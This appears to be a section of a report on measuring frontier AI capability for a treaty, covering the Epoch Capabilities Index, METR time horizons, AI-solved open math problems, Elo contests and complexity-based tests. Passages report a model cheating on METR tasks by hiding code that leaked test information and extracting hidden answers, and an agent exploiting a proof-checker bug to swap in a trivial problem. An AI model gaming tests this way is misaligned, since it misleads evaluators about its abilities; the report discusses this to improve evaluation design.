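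They also refitted the index a hundred times, dropping benchmarks at random each time. In 95% of the trials, the estimated pace of progress was equivalent to between about 10 and 15 ECI points a year. Estimated ability was about 3 ECI points higher on benchmarks whose results developers advertise than on those they don't, a difference that could be due to chance. These checks suggest that the index doesn't depend heavily on any one benchmark, but they can't reveal a bias that most of the benchmarks share. Ho and colleagues think their collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. None of the 38 benchmarks measures laboratory research or the ability to persuade people.

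Epoch AI also publishes separate indices for software engineering and mathematics. If a definition of superintelligence covers most intellectual fields, a set of such indices would be more informative than a single total, because a system could greatly raise the total by improving in only a few subjects.

Anthropic has its own version of the ECI, the AECI. *Epoch AI*, a reference page about the organisation, describes it as a copy of Epoch's program that covers about 300 models, most of them from the public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few models have scores on both the internal and the public tests, so AECI readings are not comparable with public ones. The AECI has still produced two notable signals: Claude Mythos Preview's departure from the earlier trend and a doubling in the pace of gains at Anthropic. Outsiders can't reproduce either without the internal benchmarks.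 An inspectorate could build a similar index from its own secret tests, as long as it also ran those tests on enough older models to link the index to the public scale.

### Whether a point is the same size everywhere

Statements such as "14 points a year" or "twice the pace" assume that a point represents the same amount of ability everywhere on the scale. There is a strong argument that this isn't true of the ECI or any other existing measure of AI capability.

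The spacing on the ECI comes from the logistic curve, under which a rise from 50% to 80% on a benchmark represents the same gain in ability as a rise from 80% to 94%. If the curve were instead a straight line, cut off at 0 and 100%, the first rise would represent more than twice the gain of the second. Ho and colleagues tried such a line, and it fitted the data as well as the logistic curve did, so we can't tell from the scores which spacing is right. Both versions also assume that every benchmark has a curve of the same shape. If the shapes could differ, we could tell from the scores which models were more able, but not by how much.

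The benchmarks also change along with the models, because people write new tests to separate the leading models of the day and to measure skills that matter at the time. More than half of the benchmarks in Ho and colleagues' data appeared in 2024 or 2025, around the time of the first reasoning models. Many of these newer benchmarks test programming, mathematics or long chains of steps, which reasoning models are good at. Part of the apparent acceleration in 2024 could come from this change in what the index measures.

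Equal gains in benchmark performance might correspond to unequal gains in the abilities a treaty is concerned with. A five-point gain could mean that an assistant's work is slightly more polished, or that it sometimes completes a difficult cyberattack it never completed before.

Some conclusions don't depend on the scale's spacing. Stretching part of the scale doesn't change which of two models is higher, so a model can still be compared with the leading models of an earlier date. In Epoch AI's September update, Kimi K3, a Chinese model released in July 2026, scores 157.3. That is between the scores of the models that led in February and March, so Kimi K3 was four to five months behind the frontier.

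Comparing a new leader with the past trend is less reliable, because no earlier model was as capable. Fable 5.2 is about six points above the trend, or five months ahead of it, assuming the trend continues as a straight line. But a trend that is straight on one scale can be curved on another. Over a few months the curve hardly matters unless the rescaling is extreme, so an evaluator can still use the trend to judge whether the latest model is surprisingly good. Over five years the curve could matter enormously, so forecasts of the frontier's score in 2031 deserve little trust.

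The claim that the pace of progress more than doubled is the hardest to defend. The leading non-reasoning models score between 126 and 138, and the leading reasoning models start at about 137. The two rates, 6 and 14 points a year, therefore come from almost separate parts of the scale, and comparing them is valid only if a point is the same size in both. The ratio also depends on how analysts divide the data. Epoch AI earlier split the trend at April 2024 instead of by type of model, and estimated about 8 points a year before that date and 15 after.

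The acceleration would disappear if every point above 137 were counted as a smaller gain in capability. It would be a strange coincidence for points to start representing smaller gains just where reasoning models begin, unless the new benchmarks were responsible. One way to test whether they were is to look at measures that use different tasks. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared four measures: the ECI, the length of task that models can complete as measured by METR, an evaluation group, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML alone. The first three showed progress two to three times as fast among reasoning models. The WeirdML index showed no acceleration, but it included only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which is too little to rule one out.

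The measures that sped up are concentrated in mathematics and programming, where developers can train models intensively because a computer can check the answers. Progress on these tasks probably did accelerate. It is still uncertain whether general capability accelerated as much, and an evaluator should not treat the doubled pace on the ECI as a measurement of that acceleration.

### Where "superhuman" would lie

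To set a maximum ECI in a treaty, negotiators would need to know which ECI score corresponds to superhuman general capability. The scale doesn't mark that score, and both of its fixed points are AI models. Epoch AI describes an ECI score on its own as "an abstract number" and offers a chart that converts it into expected scores on particular benchmarks.

Having people take the same benchmarks and placing them on the scale as if they were models works badly, because people and models find different things difficult. In the example with two benchmarks, B is much harder than A for the models. Suppose a human expert scores 60% on A, which corresponds to 124 on the scale, and 90% on B, which corresponds to 170. The newer model, at 152, is far better than the expert on A and far worse on B, so it makes little sense to ask whether it has passed the expert's point on the scale. The IKEA assembly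 task described earlier is a real case of the same problem.

A human reference point therefore makes most sense within a single field, where tasks that are hard for people are more likely to be hard for models too. Evaluators could build one index per field, measure leading experts on it, and count the fields in which a system outscored them. This count would match the definition of superintelligence much more closely than a total score does, but experts would have to take hundreds of difficult tests, and nobody has done this on the scale a treaty would need.

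A model with a high ECI score can also have ordinary professional weaknesses. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the organisation's standard for its employees, including the two with the highest ECI scores, around 174. Yet AI systems have by now solved mathematical problems that defeated the best human experts, so no single ECI threshold could describe both results.

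The index is least dependable at the top of the scale, where a superintelligence would appear. A system better than the experts who wrote the benchmarks would score above 90% on most of them, and scores that high carry little information. Epoch AI includes only systems with at least four scores between 10% and 90%, so such a system might have no rating until somebody added harder tests. Difficulty estimates for new tests are also unreliable at first. Ho and colleagues think theirs are probably too high for the newest benchmarks, because few models have done well on them yet.

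A relative limit would make better use of the index than a fixed maximum. Evaluators could pause training whenever a checkpoint scored clearly above the strongest model they had examined in depth, and resume it only after further tests. This rule relies on the order of models and on short distances, which the objection about spacing does not undermine. With intervals several points wide, "clearly above" would have to mean perhaps six or seven points higher, or about half a year of progress at the recent rate. The rule would show evaluators when a checkpoint had moved beyond the models they had examined, but they would need other evidence to judge how far it was from the forbidden level.

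## Measuring by human working time

The Epoch Capabilities Index has no mark for human ability, and adding one afterwards works badly because different things are difficult for people and for models. The evaluation group METR instead rates each task by how long a skilled person takes to do it, and each model by the length of the tasks it can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. This measure might appeal to treaty negotiators because everyone understands hours. The scale also has no maximum, since someone can always set a longer task.

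### How METR computes a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check each result. METR pays professionals to attempt most of the tasks, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI, and asks them to finish as quickly as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded. If three people finish in two, four and eight hours, the length is the cube root of 2 × 4 × 8, which is four hours.

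METR then connects the model to software that lets it use tools, and has it attempt each task about six times. Every attempt either passes or fails. Success usually becomes rarer as tasks get longer, and METR fits a logistic curve, the same S-shape that the ECI uses, to the decline. The formula that METR gives for the chance of success on a task of length *t* simplifies to

1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)<sup>*β*</sup>),

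where *h* is the time horizon and *β* determines how steeply success falls. The odds of success are therefore (*h*/*t*)<sup>*β*</sup>.

Suppose a model succeeds in 80% of its attempts at one-hour tasks and 20% of its attempts at 16-hour tasks. The odds are 4 to 1 on the shorter tasks and 1 to 4 on the longer ones. They fall by a factor of 16 while the length rises by a factor of 16, so *β* is 1. The odds are even at four hours, which is the model's 50% time horizon. The curve also gives a prediction for other lengths:

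| Human working time | Odds of success | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 16 to 1 | 94% |
| 1 hour | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 4 hours | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 16 hours | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| 64 hours | 1 to 16 | 6% |

METR also reports an 80% horizon, which is one hour in this example. A real fit uses around a thousand attempts at more than 200 tasks. A computer searches for the *h* and *β* that make the observed passes and failures most likely.

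Models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a four-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works unattended for four hours. Length also explains only part of what makes a task hard for a model, so a four-hour horizon doesn't imply an even chance of success on every four-hour task. METR found that GPT-5, whose horizon it then put at 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

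That pattern affects how worrying a 50% success rate is. Someone who can check the results might run a model five times and keep an attempt that works. If the attempts were independent, a 50% chance of success on each would give a 97% chance of at least one success. For GPT-5, repeated attempts would have helped mostly on the middle third.

### The people who set the times

METR's contractors have about five years of relevant experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They are skilled professionals, but METR doesn't select them as the best in their fields. A model with a long time horizon can do what such people can do given enough time, which is some way from beating the leading experts.

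The people METR times come to each task without background knowledge. A programmer who has maintained a piece of software for years knows where a fault is likely to be, while a contractor has to read the code first. METR therefore thinks its times probably overstate how long an expert would need in an ordinary job. It compares a two-hour task to two hours' work by a new hire or a freelancer.

Counting only successful attempts has the opposite effect, because people who gave up might have needed much longer. ErnestScribbler reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) and found that accounting for failed attempts raises the models' horizons by 28 to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

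The doubling time was much more stable, changing by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If every task takes half as long as METR believes, every model's horizon halves too, and the ratio between an old model's horizon and a new one's stays the same. But an error that varies with task length could distort the trend. For instance, METR might have had stronger people attempt the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler couldn't test without more data.

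So a treaty shouldn't set its limit at a fixed number of hours. If time horizons double about every four months, a 2.3-fold error equals about five months of progress. The measure is better for tracking how quickly models are improving.

### How the suite ran out of range

The horizon has grown from minutes to hours in about three years.

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
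|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The first four readings are from January 2026, when METR enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks. The new tasks raised GPT-5's measured horizon from 2 hours 18 minutes to 3 hours 34 minutes, although the model was the same. In March METR corrected a statistical mistake, and the correction lowered the readings of recent models by up to 20%. The figure for Opus 4.6 comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* by Cotra (2026), who works at METR.

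The upper end of the interval is about four times the lower end for GPT-4 and more than twelve times for Opus 4.6. If horizons double every four months, the Opus 4.6 interval covers more than a year of progress, which could be longer than the entire lead time an alarm is supposed to provide.

The interval widened because METR had too few tasks that Opus 4.6 couldn't do. Understanding AI explains that the method needs both tasks a model can solve and tasks it can't in order to bracket the model's ability. Only 31 of METR's 228 tasks take eight hours or more, and none takes more than 30 hours.

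Without that bracket, the estimate is unstable, as a variation on the earlier example shows. Suppose a stronger model succeeds on 90% of one-hour tasks and 60% of 16-hour tasks. The fitted curve crosses 50% at 30 hours. If the model instead succeeds on 70% of the 16-hour tasks, the curve crosses 50% at 91 hours. With only ten tasks of that length, one more success triples the horizon, to about three times the length of the longest task in METR's suite.

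METR reached this point in May 2026, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Evaluators could still tell that such a model was beyond the reliable range, but they could hardly have distinguished a horizon of 20 hours from one of 200, as an alarm for superintelligence would have to do.

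### Why long tasks are expensive and their times noisy

METR needed longer tasks, but people have to complete them to establish how long they take. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that getting two human times for each of 50 tasks lasting 32 hours would take at least 3,200 hours of work and probably cost more than a million dollars, excluding the cost of designing the tasks. Failed attempts would add to the cost, since METR uses only successful ones to set a task's length.

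Finding qualified people is a bigger problem than paying them, as it is with writing hard benchmark questions. Each person has to be free for most of a week and willing to work on a problem whose answer nobody needs. By January 2026, METR had measured human times for only five of its 31 longest tasks and relied on estimates for the rest.

Measured and estimated task times are both noisy. METR found that about 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and about 80% of estimates fall within a factor of four. Averaging several people's times reduces the error, but few people have attempted the long tasks.

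At the long end of the scale, the noise also biases the results upward. Suppose the suite lists a task at 20 hours. It could be a ten-hour task that a contractor did slowly or a 40-hour task that one did quickly. The first is more likely because there are more ten-hour tasks than 40-hour tasks. The longest listed times therefore tend to be too long, and a model that completes those tasks gets credit for longer tasks than it completed.

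METR tried to estimate the effect of noise in the task times by adding more noise, measuring how the horizons changed, and extrapolating back to zero noise. The result suggests that correcting for the noise would lower the best models' horizons by about 30%, though the reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60%. In a simpler check, METR treated every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task, which lowered those horizons by 10 to 15%.

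Another problem is that the logistic curve can fit failures on very easy tasks only by becoming flatter, which moves the 50% point further out. Opus 4.6 sometimes failed such tasks. When METR changed the data so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes, its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though its results were strictly better. The other reasonable curves METR tried also mostly lowered the 50% horizon, but their estimates generally stayed within the published interval.

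A few tasks can also strongly affect a model's measured time horizon. About 15% of METR's tasks are public, and leaving them out cut Opus 4.6's horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes. The difference came mainly from four tasks in machine-learning research, a kind of optimisation work at which the model was unusually strong. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on the public tasks. *How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 tasks in the earlier suite in the range that mattered most for the leading models, so a developer could raise its score by training on similar problems. An inspectorate would need many more tasks and would have to keep them all secret.

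### The November 2026 update

On November 20, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which tested public models on abilities relevant to automating AI research. The test suite includes tasks that would take people far longer than the old tasks, and more open-ended work.

On tasks with checkable answers, progress has continued at a fast exponential pace. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of tasks that models can complete has been doubling roughly every 3.6 months. METR earlier found a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025, and about four months when it used only models released since 2023.

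The new reading is high even by recent expectations. In January 2026 Cotra, a forecaster at METR, expected the longest horizon at the end of the year to be about 24 hours, and gave only a 20% chance that it would be above 40 hours, about a working week. The suite has changed since then, so the comparison is rough, but Cotra underestimated progress within a single year.

The models did worse on tasks that require judgement. In one, METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its own researchers scored the designs. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the researchers considered none of the designs useful. It also reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached a level METR calls "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless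 a design can clear the bar without being useful.

In the other task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than humans. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), an Anthropic-supported study published in August, found a similar weakness. Models chose the better of two proposals for AI safety research, using 92 pairs on which experienced researchers had strong preferences. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers' choices 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other human researchers. With only 92 pairs, the standard error is about five percentage points, so the model's score was barely distinguishable from the 50% expected from guessing.

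These tests can show that a model's judgement is worse than people's, but they are much less useful for showing that it is better. On TASTE, a model that recognised good proposals more reliably than the researchers would lose marks whenever it disagreed with them. If its score stopped rising, the model could have either stopped improving or surpassed the researchers.

The full title of Kinniment and colleagues' update adds that capabilities "are getting harder to measure". One difficulty is that the remaining work is harder to grade automatically. A program can grade a software task thousands of times, but METR's staff had to read and score the evaluation designs themselves. According to Newsroom America, METR researcher Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

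Another difficulty is that models cheat. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release in June and detected cheating more often than in any public model it had evaluated with the same standard software. In its intermediate submissions, the model once hid code that revealed information about the secret tests. In another case, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's estimated time horizon depended heavily on which cheating attempts METR caught and how it counted them.

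If evaluators score these attempts as successes, they overstate how well the model can do the task, but scoring them as failures may understate it, because the model might have found a legitimate solution if the loophole had been closed. An inspectorate could report both figures and treat the higher one as its warning. It would also have to fix the loophole and run the task again, which adds to the week or two that METR already needs for an evaluation.

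### Well-defined tasks and ordinary work

Even an accurate time horizon would apply only to the kinds of task in the suite. In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin argues that the benchmark is now widely used to gauge AI progress but isn't designed well enough for that purpose. Many others have made similar criticisms, and METR itself lists several of the main limitations. Its tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, while much real work involves other people, unstated preferences and results that no program can score. METR found that models did worse on messier tasks, and that they performed substantially worse when people judged the whole result than when a program checked it.

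Developers' internal data now show a similar pattern. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI reported in November that its models did worse on tasks assigned by its employees than on the easier-to-check tasks in METR's original suite.

Naam (2026) estimates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that, for the same models at 80% reliability, METR-style horizons are 33 times longer than those on OpenAI's internal work and 41 times longer than those on Google's. When Naam uses the best models of early September instead, the METR-style horizon is 26.7 hours, or 133 times OpenAI's figure, which would be about 12 minutes.

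The gap is probably real, but its size is uncertain. METR didn't measure those longer horizons. Naam estimates them by converting the models' ECI scores, which adds the errors of one scale to those of another. Some of the internal tasks may also be impossible, an objection Naam discusses. If more than a fifth of employees' requests are impossible or too vague, even a perfect model can't succeed on 80% of them, however short they are.

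Those 12 minutes also can't be compared directly with GPT-6 Astra's working week, because the first figure is for 80% success and the second for 50%. The required success rate alone makes a large difference. For Opus 4.6, METR's horizon was 12 hours at 50% success and a little over one hour at 80%.

Performance on office work is a better guide than performance on METR's tasks to whether a model could replace a company's staff. But some of the most dangerous work resembles METR's tasks. Breaking into a computer network, for example, has a clear criterion for success, and the attacker can try again after a failure. A short horizon on messy work is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe.

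METR also found very different time horizons in fields outside software, although the exponential trends were similar. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. As with the ECI, evaluators would do better to measure each field separately, with a different group of people as the baseline for each. The shortest horizons would then be better evidence of general capability than the software horizon is.

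### Tasks that no expert can do

Human working time could provide a common unit for very different kinds of work. *The "Length" of "Horizons"* describes METR's hope that the measure could be an "omnibenchmark" that rates roughly any model on roughly any task. But a task that no expert could complete in any amount of time has no length, so a model's success on it can't be placed on the curve. METR already estimates times for tasks that its human baseliners failed, but such an estimate is meaningful only if a better-qualified person would have succeeded.

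A long time horizon can also come from persistence rather than superior ability. A model that never tired or lost track of its work could complete a year-long software project with no ideas beyond those of a competent programmer. Conversely, a model might produce an insight that every expert had missed and need only an hour to write it down. The time horizon would not capture that achievement, because there would be no human working time to compare it with.

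Evaluators could extend the scale by timing teams. A task that needs a chemist, a statistician and a programmer may take the three of them a month, though none could do it alone. Team baselines would also bring the scale closer to the definition in *From AGI to ASI*, which compares a system with large groups of experts. But ten people working for a month could count as one month or ten, a difference of more than three doublings. METR measures tasks in serial human labour and doesn't count a bundle of independent one-hour problems as one long task. Calendar time would fit that idea best, but evaluators would also have to report the team's size.

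They could also time individuals for months. At the hourly cost implied by the earlier estimate, two attempts at each of 50 three-month tasks would take more than 50,000 hours and cost about $16 million, which a government could afford. But longer tasks have to be started earlier. If the horizon started at a working week in September 2026 and kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would reach a working year around May 2028. People being timed on year-long tasks would have to start by May 2027 to finish before then, and if any of them failed, nobody else would have time to complete the task.

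Records of past projects are a cheaper and faster way to estimate how long people take on long tasks. An evaluator could look up how long a team took to write a compiler or develop a new statistical method, then give a model the same goal and the tools of that period. The times would be rough, since few teams record which hours went into the final result, and the solution may be in the model's training data. Secret company projects are less likely to be in that data, but outside evaluators would need access to them.

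The conditions for timing people would also have to stay fixed. Many professionals now use AI in their daily work, so a new baseline might measure a person working with an earlier AI model. If better assistants halve the time people need for a task, the task becomes "shorter" even though it is no easier for anyone working alone. Evaluators would have to ban AI assistance or specify exactly which tools people could use, much as *From AGI to ASI* fixes its experts' technology at 2010.

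Using teams and longer baselines would extend the range from a week to perhaps a few years of human work. It would still leave out problems that entire fields have failed to solve, and a model solving one of these would be the most direct evidence of superhuman ability.

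## Tests above the level of the best human experts

Checking the answer to a problem can be much easier than finding it, so evaluators can set tasks that no human has completed and still grade the results. For example, nobody had solved the problems in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* open problems collection when Epoch AI chose them, but each comes with a program that checks whether a proposed solution is right.

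One of the problems is to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a square grid with 668 rows and columns, filled with 1s and −1s, in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their positions. There are far too many possible grids to try them all. But a grid has only 222,778 pairs of rows, so a computer can check a proposed solution almost instantly.

A test made up of open problems needs no human score for comparison, because everyone who tried them has failed. Solving one doesn't make a system superhuman, because mathematicians also solve open problems every year. Stronger evidence would be a system that solves open problems in many fields, much faster than people do.

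### How computers checked the Riemann proof

Most open problems in mathematics ask for a proof, which is harder to check than a grid of numbers. The proof assistant Lean automates the check. The author writes the definitions, the theorem and every step of the argument as code, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed logical rules.

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's Claude models. He released it as about 17 million lines of Lean code, without a paper. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that all the points where the zeta function equals zero lie on a single line, apart from some trivial cases (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). The zeta function encodes the prime numbers, and having these points on one line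 gives the best possible limit on how far the count of primes can stray from its predicted value.

The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof. Mathlib is Lean's shared library of definitions and theorems. According to Torres's *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (2026), the certification answers four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had posted eight days earlier.

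| Question | What the checkers did | Error this could catch |
|---|---|---|
| Does the formal statement match the mathematical one? | Used Mathlib's existing statement, which experts had vetted | A proof of some easier claim |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it without errors | Missing or broken files |
| Does the code prove that statement? | Two independent tools compared the theorem with Mathlib's version | A quietly altered definition |
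| Is the proof valid? | Ran Lean's kernel and several independently written ones | A bug in one kernel |

*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) also lists the axioms, or starting assumptions, behind the proof, which are only Lean's three standard ones. A gap in the proof would have appeared as an extra axiom. One independent kernel accepted the whole proof in under 28 minutes.

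Together, these checks make it almost certain that the Riemann hypothesis follows from the standard axioms, but they don't explain why it is true. Torres reports that written versions of the argument ran to more than 250,000 pages. In late November, a 265-page guide by Michael Rubinstein, described in Rubinstein (2026), *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, still relied on thirteen statements that it did not itself prove. An evaluator can therefore know that a system has succeeded without being able to follow what it did.

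Lean also can't check whether a formal statement means what mathematicians intended. People have to judge that, which is easier for a famous hypothesis with a vetted definition than for hundreds of obscure conjectures. A capable model might also attack the checker. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which AI agents had to prove conjectures for a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the automated checker that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly to other agents. Evaluators should therefore keep the official statement where the model can't edit it and use more than one checker.

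A Lean certificate doesn't show how much help the model had. Torres cites a *Quanta Magazine* account of Alpöge's months of repeated, expert-guided work with Claude. The Riemann proof therefore shows what a leading number theorist and a model can do together. Evaluators who want to know what a model can do alone need results produced with less guidance.

### The mathematical record of 2026

On October 6, OpenAI released hundreds of results on open mathematical problems, most of them from a single prompt. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) counted 722 papers on 372 problems from most broad areas of mathematics. OpenAI reported that the model fully solved 63% of these problems and solved special cases of another 27%. It had given the model about 4,000 problems in total, so the model fully solved about 6% of them.

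The success rate is as informative as the list of successes, because without the number of failures nobody could tell a model that solves one problem in 17 from one that solves most of them. Results took an average of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, which Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate at $100 to $1,000 per result. If failures cost the same, posing all 4,000 problems would cost between $400,000 and $4 million, which an inspectorate could afford.

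About 42% of the results came with complete Lean certificates, but four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. By then OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. Leech and colleagues consider such corrections normal for work at this level.

*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) gives the broadest count. It ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. In the six months to early December 2026, AI systems, or people who mostly relied heavily on them, resolved 32 of the top 100. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, when the most in any year was four. The recent pace is more than 60 times the average for that period, which was less than one a year.

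An older study supports this estimate of the human pace. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* followed conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia and found that half were still open after about 100 years. At that rate, people would resolve about 21 of 100 problems in 34 years. If AI kept resolving 32% of the remaining problems every six months, it would resolve half in about 11 months.

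Counting mentions measures a problem's fame, which is only loosely related to its difficulty. But many capable people have usually tried and failed to solve a much-discussed problem, so solving it is better evidence of capability than solving one nobody had seriously tried. One method can also settle several related problems, so the 32 may represent fewer separate achievements.

*Top 500 Open Math Problems* (ProofAtlas, 2026) uses a different ranking method, in which language models compared pairs of problems and judged which was more important. According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI's October release alone included apparent proofs for 90 of the 500.

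In this one field, AI systems and the people using them have come close to the standard in *From AGI to ASI*, which compares a system with tens of thousands of experts working for ten years. They resolved more of the best-known problems in six months than the profession had in the previous 34 years.

### Why open problems are hard to use as a scale

After someone publishes the solution to an open problem, later models may learn it in training, so a correct answer no longer shows that they could have found it themselves. An inspectorate could keep solutions secret and pose the same problems to later checkpoints, but only until someone else published a solution.

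The supply of good open problems is also shrinking. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao warns that people are mining them in a "non-renewable fashion". Even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can now set off a massive AI effort to solve it first, which gives researchers a reason to keep promising questions to themselves. Problems that require beating a record last longer, because each new record sets a harder target. For example, *FrontierMath* includes a search for elliptic curves of large rank, a measure of how rich a curve's rational solutions are.

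A more basic difficulty is that nobody knows how hard an open problem is until someone solves it. Some remain open because they need a profound idea, and others because nobody has combined two known methods. OpenAI's October release included a proof that the zeta function has no zeros in the outer quarter of the region where they might lie. Leech and colleagues report that the paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. The mathematician Frank Calegari said nobody had imagined proving this result without also proving the Riemann hypothesis.

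A checkpoint that solves none of the open problems on a list might be close to solving ten of them or far from it. Open problems can confirm that a system has surpassed human experts, but they give little warning that it is about to. To get that warning, evaluators need tasks with known differences in difficulty.

### Contests and relative ratings

In a contest, the difficulty comes from the opponent, so the test gets harder as systems improve. Genewein and colleagues list contests in which one side's gain is the other's loss among the candidates for testing beyond the human level. Chess shows how to turn the results into a scale. Under the Elo system, the expected score of player A against player B is

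1 / (1 + 10<sup>(*R*<sub>B</sub> − *R*<sub>A</sub>)/400</sup>),

where *R*<sub>A</sub> and *R*<sub>B</sub> are their ratings. A win counts as one point and a draw as half a point.

Suppose A is rated 3,200 and B 2,800. The exponent is −1, so A's expected score is 1/1.1, or about 91 points from 100 games. After each game, a player's rating changes by a fixed number times the actual score minus the expected score. If that number is 20, A gains 1.8 points for a win and loses 18.2 for a loss. Over many games, the ratings settle where expected scores match actual scores.

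The rating curve has the same shape as the one behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, and only the differences between ratings matter. But people can play in the same contests, which gives the scale a human reference point. This reference point becomes hard to use when a program is far ahead of people. A human expert rated 800 points below a program would expect to score one point in 100 games, and one rated 1,200 points below would expect one point in 1,000. No expert will play enough games to distinguish these cases.

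Evaluators can use programs of intermediate strength to estimate how far a system is above a human expert. If one program is 400 points above the expert, a second is 400 above the first, and a third is 400 above the second, adding these differences puts the third 1,200 points above the expert. The total may be wrong, because a system can beat one opponent by exploiting a quirk that others lack.

An inspectorate could use contests between AI models as a simple warning. If a new checkpoint scores 91 out of 100 points against the strongest model that evaluators have examined, it is far ahead of that model in that contest, even if no human can follow the play. But winning one kind of contest doesn't show general capability, since superhuman chess programs can do almost nothing except play chess. Contests in negotiation or in attacking and defending computer networks would cover more of the capabilities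 relevant to a treaty. They would still leave out much of general capability, including fields such as medicine and history, where there is no natural opponent.

### Difficulty measured in bits

A test could also avoid human comparisons if evaluators could calculate the difficulty of its questions in advance. Algorithmic information theory offers a way to do this through Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given sequence. A million digits that alternate between 0 and 1 need only a very short program, while a million coin tosses almost certainly need one about as long as the sequence. Genewein and colleagues suggest that tests graded by this kind of complexity might not saturate at the human level.

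Two problems limit the idea in this form. No program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in general, and the shortest program might take an impossibly long time to run. The computer scientist Leonid Levin's version, called Kt, counts running time as well:

Kt = the minimum of *ℓ*(*p*) + log<sub>2</sub> *τ*(*p*),

where *ℓ*(*p*) is the length of program *p* in bits and *τ*(*p*) is the number of steps it takes. The minimum is over all programs that produce the answer. Each extra bit doubles the work that a systematic search might need.

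Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, built a working test on this measure. The model gets the start of a sequence and has to produce the next five terms. One example begins H, H, L, B, B, C, the first letters of the chemical elements in order. The test uses a hint in plain English instead of a computer program, and a small language model is the reference machine that runs the hint.

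The less probability the reference model assigns to a hint, given the sequence, the more bits the hint adds to the difficulty. A hint with a probability of one in 1,024 adds 10 bits. If the model then produces 1,024 tokens, or word fragments, on its way to the right answer, that adds another 10, for a total of 20 bits. If it can continue the sequence without a hint, only the running time adds to the difficulty.

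Each sequence also needs a single defensible answer. After *a, b, b, c, c*, the next letter is *c* if each letter appears one more time than the one before it, but *d* if every letter after the first appears twice. The test includes such a sequence only if showing more terms rules out the unintended rule. The test's author starts from the rule, and so knows the answer even when no leading model can find it.

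Of 151 generated items, 51 passed every filter with Qwen3-14B, a small open model, as the reference. Twelve models then took the test, and they tended to do worse on harder items (the correlation between difficulty and success was −0.79). GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest ability. Its fitted success rate fell below one third at a difficulty of 190 bits, and the hardest item was at 380 bits. A much weaker model therefore helped create and grade questions well beyond the ability of the best model tested.

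The range of difficulty beyond GPT-5.6 Sol depends heavily on the reference model. It shrank from 190 bits to nine with Phi-4, another small model, and disappeared with the smaller Qwen3-8B. The calculated difficulty is also only an upper limit, because an undiscovered hint might take fewer bits. The improbability of the visible terms alone had a correlation of −0.68 with success, so the more elaborate measure predicted success only moderately better.

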